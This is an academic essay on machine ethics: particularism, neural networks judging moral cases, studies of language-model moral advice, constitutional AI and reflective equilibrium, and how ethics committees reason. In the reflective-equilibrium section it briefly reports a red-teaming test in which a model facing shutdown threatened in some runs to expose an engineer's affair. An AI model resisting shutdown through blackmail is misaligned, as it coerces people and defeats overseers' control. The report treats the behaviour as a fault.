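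A simpler argument for finitude is that ethicists have finite brains and limited experience. Unless something in their thinking is beyond any computer, a finite program could in principle reproduce their judgements, good and bad. But that program might be too long and tangled for anyone to read as a set of principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a paper on modelling moral thought with neural networks, makes a related distinction by focusing on *surveyable* standards, those of limited length and complexity. Particularism could be true of surveyable principles even if a computer could do everything that ethicists do.

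Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005) discusses transduction, which is inference directly from known cases to a new one without first accepting a general rule. Harman argues from statistical learning theory that transduction can be more effective than generalising first, and so can be reasonable. He extends the result to moral judgement but considers whether people actually think this way a difficult empirical question.

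A program could store ethicists' verdicts and give each new case the verdict of the most similar stored case, without ever stating a principle. This would support Dancy's claim that moral judgement can be rational without principles, and show that a computer can judge cases without them too. But the program would still need a fixed way of describing cases and measuring how similar they are. If somebody's race affected the measure, it would affect the verdicts, and a critic would have no written rule in which to find the mistake.

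Dancy also thinks that people learn from earlier cases. In his view, a feature that mattered before might matter again, so a person should check whether it does and never infer that it must. GenEth makes that stronger inference whenever it applies a clause to a new case. A program that followed Dancy's advice would use past cases to select which features to check, and would need some other way to determine how they bear on the new case.

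Some particularists also deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that this leaves them with no clear idea of what a reason is. To say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act normally means that it contributes to the verdict in some way that can be specified, and if there is no such way, the phrase is a metaphor. This is a problem for Dancy more than for programmers, who have to specify how reasons combine in order to write a program.

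### The argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) claims that computing itself limits machines that infer moral principles from data about human behaviour. The argument applies the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

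Passamonti imagines a military drone sent to bomb an airbase. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, it detects civilians near the target and has to reconsider. If its program never finishes, the drone will carry on and bomb the base without having decided to. Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that predicts whether the drone will reach a decision. Turing's proof rules out such a machine, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone is not one.

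The argument misuses the theorem. Turing showed that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will. GenEth's driving rule, which it learned from cases, has five clauses and five duties, so checking whether one act is preferable to another takes at most 25 comparisons. An ordinary neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers also performs a fixed number of operations, whatever it has learned. Passamonti says that his conclusion holds for any machine learning model because nobody can read what such a model has learned, but we can know that a calculation will end without understanding what it means.

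A program with no natural stopping point, such as one that keeps searching for better options, can have a time limit. The drone's designers could make it abort the mission if it has not reached a decision within two seconds. Passamonti might object that running out of time isn't deciding. That is a fair point about the drone's agency, but it has nothing to do with the halting problem. A program certain to finish in a thousand years would be as useless to the drone as one that never halts, and Passamonti himself requires decisions within the time available.

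Passamonti's comparison with people is no stronger. He says that a human operator would always decide, perhaps by asking a superior officer, but he offers no evidence, and people sometimes freeze or argue until it is too late. He also assumes, without trying to prove it, that moral reasoning can be written as an algorithm. If human moral reasoning is an algorithm, Turing's theorem applies to it as well as to the drone's, and by his standard people are not moral agents either. If it isn't, that would be the important difference between people and machines, and he would need to argue for it separately.

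Limits on time and memory are a more realistic concern, and they affect people as well as machines. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off that any reasoner with limited resources faces between how many people and interests it considers and how far it follows the consequences for each. A drone with two seconds left could consider everyone near the airbase or work out in detail what would happen to a few of them, and its human operator would face the same choice.

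## Neural networks and language models that judge cases without stated duties

Dancy offered prototypes as one explanation of how people could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might offer another. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of the links between simple units until its outputs match a set of examples. METHAD is a network of this kind, but its designers labelled some of its nodes with the principles of medical ethics. A network that has no such labels and learns from cases alone is a better test of Dancy's suggestion.

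### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini built neural networks that judge cases without stated duties in work published between 2006 and 2013. His Moral Case Classifier takes short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die, and classifies each act as permissible or impermissible. The descriptions draw on six motives and eight consequences.

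The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Eight input units encode each phrase and feed 24 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the values of the hidden units to 24 context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. The hidden units therefore respond to "kills" in combination with "Jill". The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

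Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target output stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also learns a verdict on each incomplete description. For a killing in self-defence, it might learn that "Jill kills Jack" is impermissible, and then that the act is permissible once the motive is added. Subcase training worked far better. Some networks could not learn their cases by the straight method, and the rest always learned faster from subcases.

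This result is awkward for Dancy because a verdict on "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence attached, works much like a default rule against killing. It applies to every such killing unless a later phrase changes it. The more successful training method supplied something close to that rule, although the network does not contain the rule itself.

In the simulations he described in 2013, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. A network of this size with the standard design has about 800 adjustable weights, enough to memorise 59 verdicts without learning anything general. But when Guarini plotted all 326 cases by the hidden-unit values they produced, the permissible and impermissible ones separated neatly along a single axis, so the network had arranged the test cases in the same way as the training cases.

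### Changing a verdict

Guarini also wanted to model how people revise their verdicts. One method uses contrast cases, which differ in a single feature but receive different verdicts. His examples come from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. Thomson imagined that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist while you slept, because he needs your kidneys to filter his blood. He will die if you disconnect yourself. Most people think you may do so anyway, and Thomson argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too.

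Guarini trained the network to classify it as permissible to allow someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill someone for the same purpose. These two cases form a contrast pair. Anyone who doubts that the difference between killing and allowing to die should matter so much here has a reason to change one of the verdicts.

His first experiments, from 2006, suggested that networks could classify a non-trivial range of cases without moral principles, but that reclassifying a case was harder. This is not surprising, because a trained network classifies each case separately, and no step compares two verdicts and rejects one. Comparing contrast cases also means isolating a feature and asking whether it should make a difference, which is close to considering a principle.

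Guarini uses the later network to partly explain why Thomson's analogy persuades people. The network's 24 hidden units represent each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. The case of killing to escape a burden lies on the impermissible side, but Guarini argues that in one sense it is more similar to the permissible cases. He measures this similarity with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of points is spread. For example, one group might have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and another an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 5 is equally far from both averages, but it is about 1.7 standard deviations from the first and 5 from the second, so it fits the first group better.

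The network received no information about which cases resemble each other, so this similarity is a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini compares this with the way children come to recognise similarities that nobody has taught them. But he admits that similarity can be measured in many ways and that the best one is not always obvious. An opponent of Thomson's argument could look for a measure that places the two cases far apart.

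### What the network learned

Guarini describes the network's behaviour with contributory standards, his term for principles that work like prima facie duties. In a strong version, each feature always contributes the same amount in the same direction. He prefers a weaker version, in which the direction stays the same but the amount can vary with the other features. He argues that this version describes the network better than Dancy's holism does. GenEth's lower bounds have a similar structure.

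This shows that a network can learn from cases without becoming holistic, but not that moral reasons themselves have this structure. A network with hidden units can also learn reversals if the training verdicts contain enough of them. If the verdicts about Jack and Jill contained few reversals, the network had little opportunity to learn them.

*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a separate doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain degrees of similarity between cases. One case can be closer to a second than to a third if features count in stable directions, but it is less clear what would make it closer if any feature might count in any direction.

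The designer also helped the network by choosing the six motives and eight consequences. Delphi, a language model from 2021, accepted questions in ordinary English instead. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgements (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, *Incoherent by Design?*, 2026). Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models answer moral questions without special training in ethics.

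### Comparing a model's advice with an ethicist's

The best-known comparison of a language model with a professional ethicist is by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The two sets of advice did not differ significantly in perceived nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

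The ratings show that people like the model's advice, but not that it matches an ethicist's verdicts. GPT-4o could recommend the opposite of Appiah's advice and still receive a higher rating. The evaluators were members of the public, whereas in the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test ethicists gave their own answers. The study also involved only one ethicist, and its model dates from 2024.

Style may explain part of the preference, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about the earlier experiment in which participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans. The human answers in that experiment came from undergraduates, who were easier to outperform than Appiah. Trust in such advice also depends on whether readers know its source, according to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

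A more direct comparison was less favourable to the models. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003, made predictions of these ratings that correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

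A model's predictions can correlate highly with people's ratings and still have large errors. If people rate three acts −2, 1 and 2, and a model predicts −4, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is wrong. This error doesn't change the ranking of the acts from worst to best, but it matters if someone wants to add the ratings or trade one consideration against another, because the distances between the ratings then affect the answer, as they did with MedEthEx's scores.

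### Whether a model agrees with itself

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can give different verdicts on the same question. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models about two well-known dilemmas 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it.

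GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. Most of the remaining answers discussed the dilemma without choosing. In the footbridge dilemma, it never recommended pushing the man. OpenAI's o1-mini recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, but its footbridge answers were very inconsistent. It recommended pushing the man in 40.1% of them, advised against it in 19.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%.

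Averaging such answers would give one verdict per question, but not necessarily a good one. An ethicist who is unsure about a dilemma can explain what makes it hard, but a user who asks GPT-4o once may get a confident yes or no, and couldn't tell from that answer alone that the model often gives the opposite one.

Nokhiz and colleagues ran a more demanding test of consistency, in which they told models to reason as deontologists (who judge acts by moral rules), utilitarians or virtue ethicists. For each scenario and school of thought, they asked a model three versions of the question. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the answers into statements of modal logic, which can express what is obligatory or permissible. The researchers then checked each pair of the three answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the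 scenario and the school.

The three models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, all small models that anyone can download. The study did not test the much larger models that companies now sell, so the 78% may not apply to language models in general.

Some of the contradictions may also be less serious than they sound. The three questions differed in style and slightly in moral tension, so a careful person might answer them differently too. The translation into logic could also create contradictions. If a model gives one answer that lying is wrong and another that a particular lie is permissible, a strict logical translation makes them contradictory. Ross would consider them consistent, because other duties can outweigh the duty not to lie. A default logic would be a fairer test for models that reason as he did.

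Another approach is to vary a case gradually and see where the verdict changes. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, give the example of a model acting as a legal adviser. It might reveal a client's secret only if the secret concerns an imminent threat to someone, or it might also do so for a vaguer threat that depends on other people's actions. A series of similar cases could locate the threshold. It could also expose inconsistency, if a model broke confidence over the vague threat but not the imminent one.

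### Inferring a duty from a person's choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the reason behind a person's choices, which is harder than reaching the same verdict. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and those doctors might all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that has understood her reason will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has picked up only the coincidence will recommend more family doctors.

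The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. It uses all of Ross's seven duties except gratitude, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. It combines these with 20 pairs of superficial preferences, such as formal or informal address. A model receives 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between AI systems. For instance, the user might choose a harmless, formal system over a just, informal one in every example. The model must then predict her choice between a harmless, informal system and a just, formal one.

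A model generalises from the duty if it picks the harmless system, and from the style if it picks the formal one. The score, which is the proportion of answers that follow the duty or value, was 0.30 across nine models and 104,725 answers. Every model scored significantly below 0.5, the score expected from choosing at random. The number of examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

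Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and telling them explicitly to generalise from the underlying value. The table gives the results.

| Model | Examples only | With explicit instruction | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
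| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Step-by-step reasoning worsened the results, apparently because the models' written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. The explicit instruction helped a little. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

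A low score does not always mean the model made a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and so cannot establish that the user cares about harm rather than formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value, and they suggest that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw scores. People may not score 1 either. In one of the human checks, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value she preferred, so the check did not measure how well people infer the value for themselves.

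Still, the results illustrate the gap between verdicts and reasons. GenEth avoids this problem because an ethicist enters the relevant features, and she would never include formality. A language model has to pick them out of ordinary text. The newest models in the table date from April 2025, and later ones could do better or worse. The benchmark also tests predictions about a user from examples in a prompt, so it does not measure how a model itself would resolve a conflict of duties, or what it would learn from being trained on such examples.

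### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Language models, unlike Guarini's network, can write out their reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates this reasoning as well as the outcome. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *MET* that *MoReBench* adapts its rubrics to each dilemma. This should suit particularists, since a consideration on one case's rubric need not appear on another's. Lee and colleagues object that the rubrics are coarse, don't draw on moral theory, exist only in English and take a lot of work to write. The benchmark also relies on human judgement about which reasons matter in each case and so belong on the rubric.

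Lee and colleagues' method gives a model a list of 37 "grounds" from philosophy and psychology, such as rights, responsibility and the balance of harm and benefit. The model selects the grounds most relevant to the dilemma, then uses them to reach a decision. Models often did not use most of the grounds they had selected.

In one example, a fire chief in Oregon thought that he and his crew could keep the wood from 25 alder trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down, and the state's ethics commission reprimanded him. The model had to decide whether punishing him was acceptable to someone who values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. The intended answer was that the case is ambiguous. The model selected ten grounds but explicitly mentioned only two, both of which favoured upholding ethical standards, and concluded that the punishment was acceptable.

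Here the list of reasons was much better than the model's use of it. A reader who saw only the list would think the model had considered the chief's case from many sides.

Lee and colleagues then trained models on their own chains of reasoning, keeping only those that ended in the intended answer. This raised the average score across three sets of dilemmas by 4.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 3.0 for Qwen3-8B and 0.6 for Gemma3-4B. All three models are small, and the scores measure whether the final decisions were correct. The training used correct answers as a stand-in for good reasoning, so it would also keep a chain that reached the right answer for a poor reason.

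### Written constitutions

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method of training a language model with a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and an AI model that applies them provides much of the feedback that would otherwise come from people. The term "constitution" now also refers to longer documents that describe how a model should behave.

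Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026 that distinguishes clear rules from judgement, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Rules make a model's behaviour predictable and easier to evaluate, but they "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad results if a model follows them rigidly. Judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules cannot. The paper argues that a constitution favouring judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. Such documents still contain rules and prohibitions, along with guidance on resolving conflicts.

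Ross left conflicts between duties to judgement for a similar reason, and with the same drawback. When a constitution leaves a conflict to judgement, people cannot tell from the text what the model will do and have to test it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that models also need "meta-principles" for balancing the values in a constitution, much as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge has principles for deciding when rights outweigh other aims. Rawls made a similar demand when he called an unranked list of principles half a conception. But if Ross is right, the meta-principles will also have exceptions and require judgement.

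*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that abstract words in a constitution get their content from the text a model has learned from, so models with different training data could interpret the same sentence about fairness differently. A constitution is easy to read, but it does not record a model's principles the way GenEth's clauses record the rule GenEth applies.

### Whether training resembles reflective equilibrium

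Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers have unwittingly adopted a process with the structure of wide reflective equilibrium. In his account, the text a model first learns from resembles a person's confused initial moral reactions. Example answers and human preferences then filter this material, much as Rawls filtered reactions to obtain considered judgements. Repeated feedback and retraining correspond to the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements.

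| Part of the method | What plays this part, according to Brophy | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgements | the text from which the model first learns | developers, by selecting the text |
| Considered judgements | example answers and human preferences | developers and the people who give feedback |
| Principles | the model's learned behaviour, or the constitution | training changes the behaviour, developers change the constitution |
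| Background theories | ethical theories, laws, scientific knowledge, system prompts, and the constitution again | researchers and lawmakers change some, developers the rest |

Brophy puts a model's constitution among the principles in one part of his account and among the background theories in another. This matters because Daniels required background theories to support the principles on partly independent grounds. If the constitution serves as both, that independent check is missing. Brophy notes that developers supply the constitution, whereas psychology or economics would have support of its own.

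Brophy also treats a model's answers as its considered judgements when he discusses red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was about to be shut down, and in some runs the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy describes this as a disequilibrium between the model's judgements under stress and its background theories. But in reflective equilibrium, a conflict between a judgement and a principle counts somewhat against both, and nobody would take the blackmail as a reason to doubt the principle against it. Developers treat such an answer as a fault to correct, so it does not function as a considered judgement.

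The human preferences are better candidates, but many would fail Rawls's conditions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse abstract principles they have never thought about seriously. They may also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The paper suggests forcing people to make trade-offs, to test whether the principles they endorse predict their judgements about concrete cases. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes a problem that remains even when people consider their preferences carefully, which is that these may not match the judgements of the model's later users.

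Brophy concedes the most important difference, that revision mostly runs in one direction. Under constitutional AI, the model revises its answers to fit the principles, but the principles don't change. The newer method in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains a model to check a draft against whatever constitution the user supplies, with a different constitution drawn at random for each training prompt. The model then writes out how it assessed the draft against each principle and why it made changes. Users can therefore easily replace the principles, but the model has no procedure for objecting to them.

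Constitutions change, as Anthropic's new one shows, but people revise them between rounds of training. Brophy therefore says that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. On that reading, his claim is plausible but modest. A company that revised its constitution whenever it conflicted with carefully considered judgements about cases would be using reflective equilibrium, with the model as a source of examples. Brophy recommends that companies do this more deliberately and consult a wider range of people. He also suggests having models with different moral outlooks debate each other, and prompting a model to reconsider its past judgements as new cases arise.

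Asscher and Musolesi caution that training optimises a fixed objective, such as a score that combines several goals, and that the resulting behaviour reflects the weight given to each goal. They find the comparison with reflective equilibrium useful but deny that optimisation amounts to it, because reflective equilibrium involves revising the substance of principles and judgements.

They are right about present training methods, but maximising a fixed score alone does not explain why, because the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues also does this. The difference is that the agent in that model can revise both her principles and her judgements, whereas ordinary training changes the numbers inside the language model and keeps the principles and human preferences fixed. In this respect, ordinary training is closer to MedEthEx.

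*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a version of reflective equilibrium that runs on language models, and associates greater coherence with greater accuracy and truthfulness. This result is encouraging for factual questions, where researchers can check the answers independently. They can seldom do so for moral questions, and a set of moral views can become more coherent by dropping correct judgements.

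Models could also help people use the method themselves. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that they could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgements. The doctor in the earlier example wanted both to do what was best for her patients' health and to accept their refusals. A model could show her the conflict and suggest that she consider how autonomous each refusal was. But Neuman warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or offer safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. If the model told the doctor to "balance health and autonomy with compassion", she would still not know whether to accept a refusal.

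## How ethicists reach their verdicts in practice

MedEthEx, GenEth and METHAD all learned from ethicists' answers, so their designers had to rely on reasoning that they mostly could not observe. There are three kinds of evidence about that reasoning. Members of ethics committees have described their discussions, scholars have reconstructed the reasoning behind published decisions and articles, and psychologists have varied the order or wording of cases and recorded how the answers change. The committee members' accounts cover real decisions but depend on the memory and opinions of whoever gives them. The experiments avoid that problem but mostly use short imaginary cases.

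### The National Commission

In 1974 the United States Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, Congress was responding largely to well-publicised abuses of research subjects. The commission's eleven members had to recommend rules for research on groups such as children and prisoners. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff, and the bioethicist Albert Jonsen was a commissioner.

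In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin recalls that the commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. For example, someone unsure whether researchers may take an extra blood sample from a healthy child could compare this with a routine check-up, which is plainly acceptable, and with giving the child an untested drug, which plainly isn't. When the commissioners did disagree, they knew exactly what they disagreed about. The confusion began only when they tried to say which principles justified their conclusions, with the Catholics giving Catholic principles and the humanists giving humanist ones.

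Jonsen and Toulmin defended casuistry, or reasoning from case to case, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In their view, moral understanding lies mainly in recognising typical examples of cruelty, kindness, truth-telling and so on, which even a small child can do. People then judge a harder case by how closely it resembles these examples.

Defenders of principles reply that the commission did have principles, which it set out in the Belmont Report. Jonsen and Toulmin both helped to write that report, and the chapter from the National Academies says the commission's recommendations rested on its principles. Beauchamp, who also worked on the report, notes that the commission struggled with principles from 1974 onwards. The dates give each side some support. The commission published its recommendations on fetuses in 1975 and on prisoners in 1976, but did not finish the Belmont Report until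 1978, so its members could not have derived those recommendations from the finished list. They may still have had similar principles in mind.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, calls the commission's agreement an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement among people who reach the same conclusion from different premises. On this view, the Catholic and humanist principles may both have led commissioners to the shared conclusions. Toulmin came to suspect that they didn't, and that each commissioner cited principles mainly to reconcile the group's conclusions with his or her other commitments.

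Toulmin's testimony cannot settle whether the commissioners used principles to reach their verdicts, because someone who cites a principle after a discussion may or may not have used it during the discussion. His testimony is also about principles in the sense of whole moral outlooks. People who disagree about those can still agree that a risk to a child counts against an experiment, and they could hardly compare cases without some agreement of that kind.

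This is encouraging for a program like GenEth, which takes relevant features and verdicts as input but doesn't need an underlying philosophy. It is less encouraging for the reason model of precedent, under which commissioners who gave different reasons for the same verdict would set different precedents.

### What a committee's agreement records

Benjamin also points out that committees reach agreement in several ways. Their members may share both a conclusion and the reasons for it, share only the conclusion, compromise, or agree to accept the result of a vote. A program can't determine which of these happened from the final recommendation alone.

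In the 1980s, the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a British committee on embryo research. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, while others thought its status was much lower and that the medical benefits justified research. The majority of the committee recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Benjamin treats this as a compromise whose supporters kept personal views more or less at odds with it. A program trained on the recommendation might infer that the embryo's claims begin to outweigh the benefits on day 15, although possibly nobody on the committee believed that.

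Committees also have reasons to agree that are unrelated to whether their verdict is correct. Morris Abram, who chaired a later American commission on medical ethics, wrote with Susan Wolf that such a body has only the power of persuasion and so needs to be nearly unanimous. Most of his commissioners did not want to say that people have a right to health care, but the staff did. The commission settled on a weaker "societal obligation" to provide access. Critics complained that this wording hid a disagreement about justice that the commission should have discussed openly.

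In 1991 the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages the American transplant system, considered how to allocate organs when medical benefit, justice and patients' autonomy conflict. Benjamin, who was a member, reports that the committee rejected a fixed ranking of the three because any ranking would have unacceptable results in some situations. It also rejected judging each case by intuition, because people's intuitions differ so widely that transplant centres would reach deadlock or follow different policies. Instead, it gave medical benefit and justice equal status and said that no policy should pursue either one single-mindedly.

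Ross would have agreed with the committee about fixed rankings, but he left conflicts to the judgement of the person facing them, which a national system could not do. A programmer would also have to decide whether equal status means giving medical benefit and fairness equal weights in a sum or requiring every policy to meet a minimum standard on both. The two methods would give different results for a policy that produced a very large medical benefit but was grossly unfair.

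The same committee could not agree on whether patients with alcohol-related liver failure should compete equally for transplants, even if they had stopped drinking. The subcommittee drafting the document split 3–2 in an informal vote, and the final version set out the arguments on both sides. In another case that Benjamin describes, a hospital committee spent two years discussing whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses have the same right as other adult Witnesses to refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. Some members thought they do, while some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. The committee eventually left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

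These are cases without a consensus to learn from, and the Andersons would keep machines away from them. Machine Ethics, their project's website, lists establishing cases of general agreement as the first step in their method. But a program also needs a way to detect when a case falls outside that agreement. MedEthEx has no input for pregnancy, so it would treat a pregnant Witness's fully autonomous refusal like any other and advise the doctor to accept it. That may be the right answer, but the program's output would not show that ethicists disagree about it. METHAD does cover pregnancy, but its team sometimes had to predict a committee's answer, and committees may have no agreed answer to this question. One improvement would be to record "no agreement" as a verdict, so that a program could learn when to refer a case to people.

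### An engineering board and SIROCCO

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has published opinions on engineers' conduct since the 1950s. Each opinion describes a situation, cites provisions of the society's code of ethics and often compares the situation with earlier cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, reconstructs the board's reasoning from these opinions.

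An intensional definition states a general condition, such as "divisible by two" for even numbers, whereas an extensional definition gives examples. McLaren argued that the provisions of an ethical code are too abstract to deduce verdicts from. For instance, the code tells engineers to put public safety first and keep clients' information confidential, but much of the meaning of these provisions is extensional, coming from the cases in which the board has applied them.

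In one case, tenants were suing their landlord to make him repair their building. His lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural defects that the lawsuit did not mention and that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer told the engineer to keep this confidential, and he did. The board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically. In another case, an engineer inspected a house for a possible buyer and sent a copy of his report to the seller's estate agent. The board ruled that he should have kept the report confidential. Together, the two opinions clarify what confidentiality requires better than the code does.

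McLaren's program, SIROCCO, uses such opinions to find material relevant to a new case. A person first translates the case into a restricted language, as a list of events in order of time, with the people involved and an action from a fixed vocabulary. The program then works in three steps:

1. It compares the types of event in the new case with those in its stored cases, ignoring their order, and makes a shortlist.
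2. It compares the shortlisted cases in more detail, trying to match people, actions and the order of events, especially the facts that the board treated as decisive.
3. It uses the links that the board made between facts, provisions and earlier cases to suggest which provisions and cases may be relevant. It can also suggest that one provision may override another.

SIROCCO suggests relevant provisions and earlier cases but gives no verdict on whether the engineer acted ethically, because McLaren thought people should decide that. He tested it on unseen cases by comparing its suggestions with the provisions and earlier cases the board had cited. Its suggestions matched the board's citations better than those of a version without the board's links between provisions and facts, and better than those of a program that searched for similar text. However, the match was only partial, and a provision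 the board didn't cite may still be relevant.

The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compares verdicts, whereas McLaren's test compares the materials people use to construct reasons. A program could do well on either test and badly on the other. SIROCCO also relies on people to make some of the ethical judgements in advance. For example, a person who describes the building's defects as an immediate danger to the tenants has already identified the most important fact in the case.

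### Specification and balancing

Bioethicists usually say they resolve conflicts between principles by specification or balancing. The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification in 1990 as an alternative both to deducing verdicts from principles and to weighing principles by intuition. Specifying a norm means making it more definite, for example by saying who must do what, when, or by what means. The added details must be relevant to the original norm, and anything that satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original.

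Suppose a norm requires lawyers to pursue their clients' interests by all lawful means, and a lawyer could help his client by ruining an innocent witness's reputation. He can specify the norm to cover only means that are both lawful and ethical, which removes the conflict. Richardson judges a specification by whether it makes a person's norms more coherent as a whole, so his method is a form of reflective equilibrium.

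MedEthEx's scale for autonomy contains a specification of this kind. "Respect a patient's refusal" becomes "respect a refusal if the patient understands her illness and is free of undue pressure", so the deluded cancer patient's refusal counts for less. The program's designers took this change from existing work by bioethicists rather than having the program derive it.

Beauchamp and Childress use both specification and balancing. They keep balancing because the reasons one principle outweighs another in a particular case often don't apply to cases in general, so no sensible specification would capture them. They also limit when one principle may override another. For example, the override must have a realistic chance of achieving its aim, there must be no morally preferable alternative, and it must infringe the other principle no more than necessary. MedEthEx can't check for a better alternative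 because it considers only two acts. A good ethicist might suggest a third, such as having the worker ask a relative or a chaplain to talk to the patient.

Verdicts alone do not show whether an ethicist balanced duties or specified a norm, because anyone can restate a verdict reached by balancing as a specified norm. An ethicist who specified a norm should apply it again in new cases that it covers, but one who balanced may decide those cases differently. If Beauchamp and Childress are right about balancing, a rule learned from an ethicist's past verdicts will sometimes give a different answer than the ethicist would.

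These are accounts of how ethicists should reason, and ethicists may reason differently in practice. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* reports that Beauchamp and Childress arrived at their four principles by examining considered judgements in biomedicine. But principles can fit people's judgements without being the ones people use to make them. Rawls recognised this when he distinguished the explication of judgements from their causes.

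*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* explains that clinical ethics consultants could not spend every day debating which moral theory is correct, so they turned to more practical approaches such as casuistry and principlism. The system's designers chose principlism because its factors are common to all types of case and are easy to translate into machine-readable values. These are good engineering reasons, but they are not evidence that consultants think in terms of those factors.

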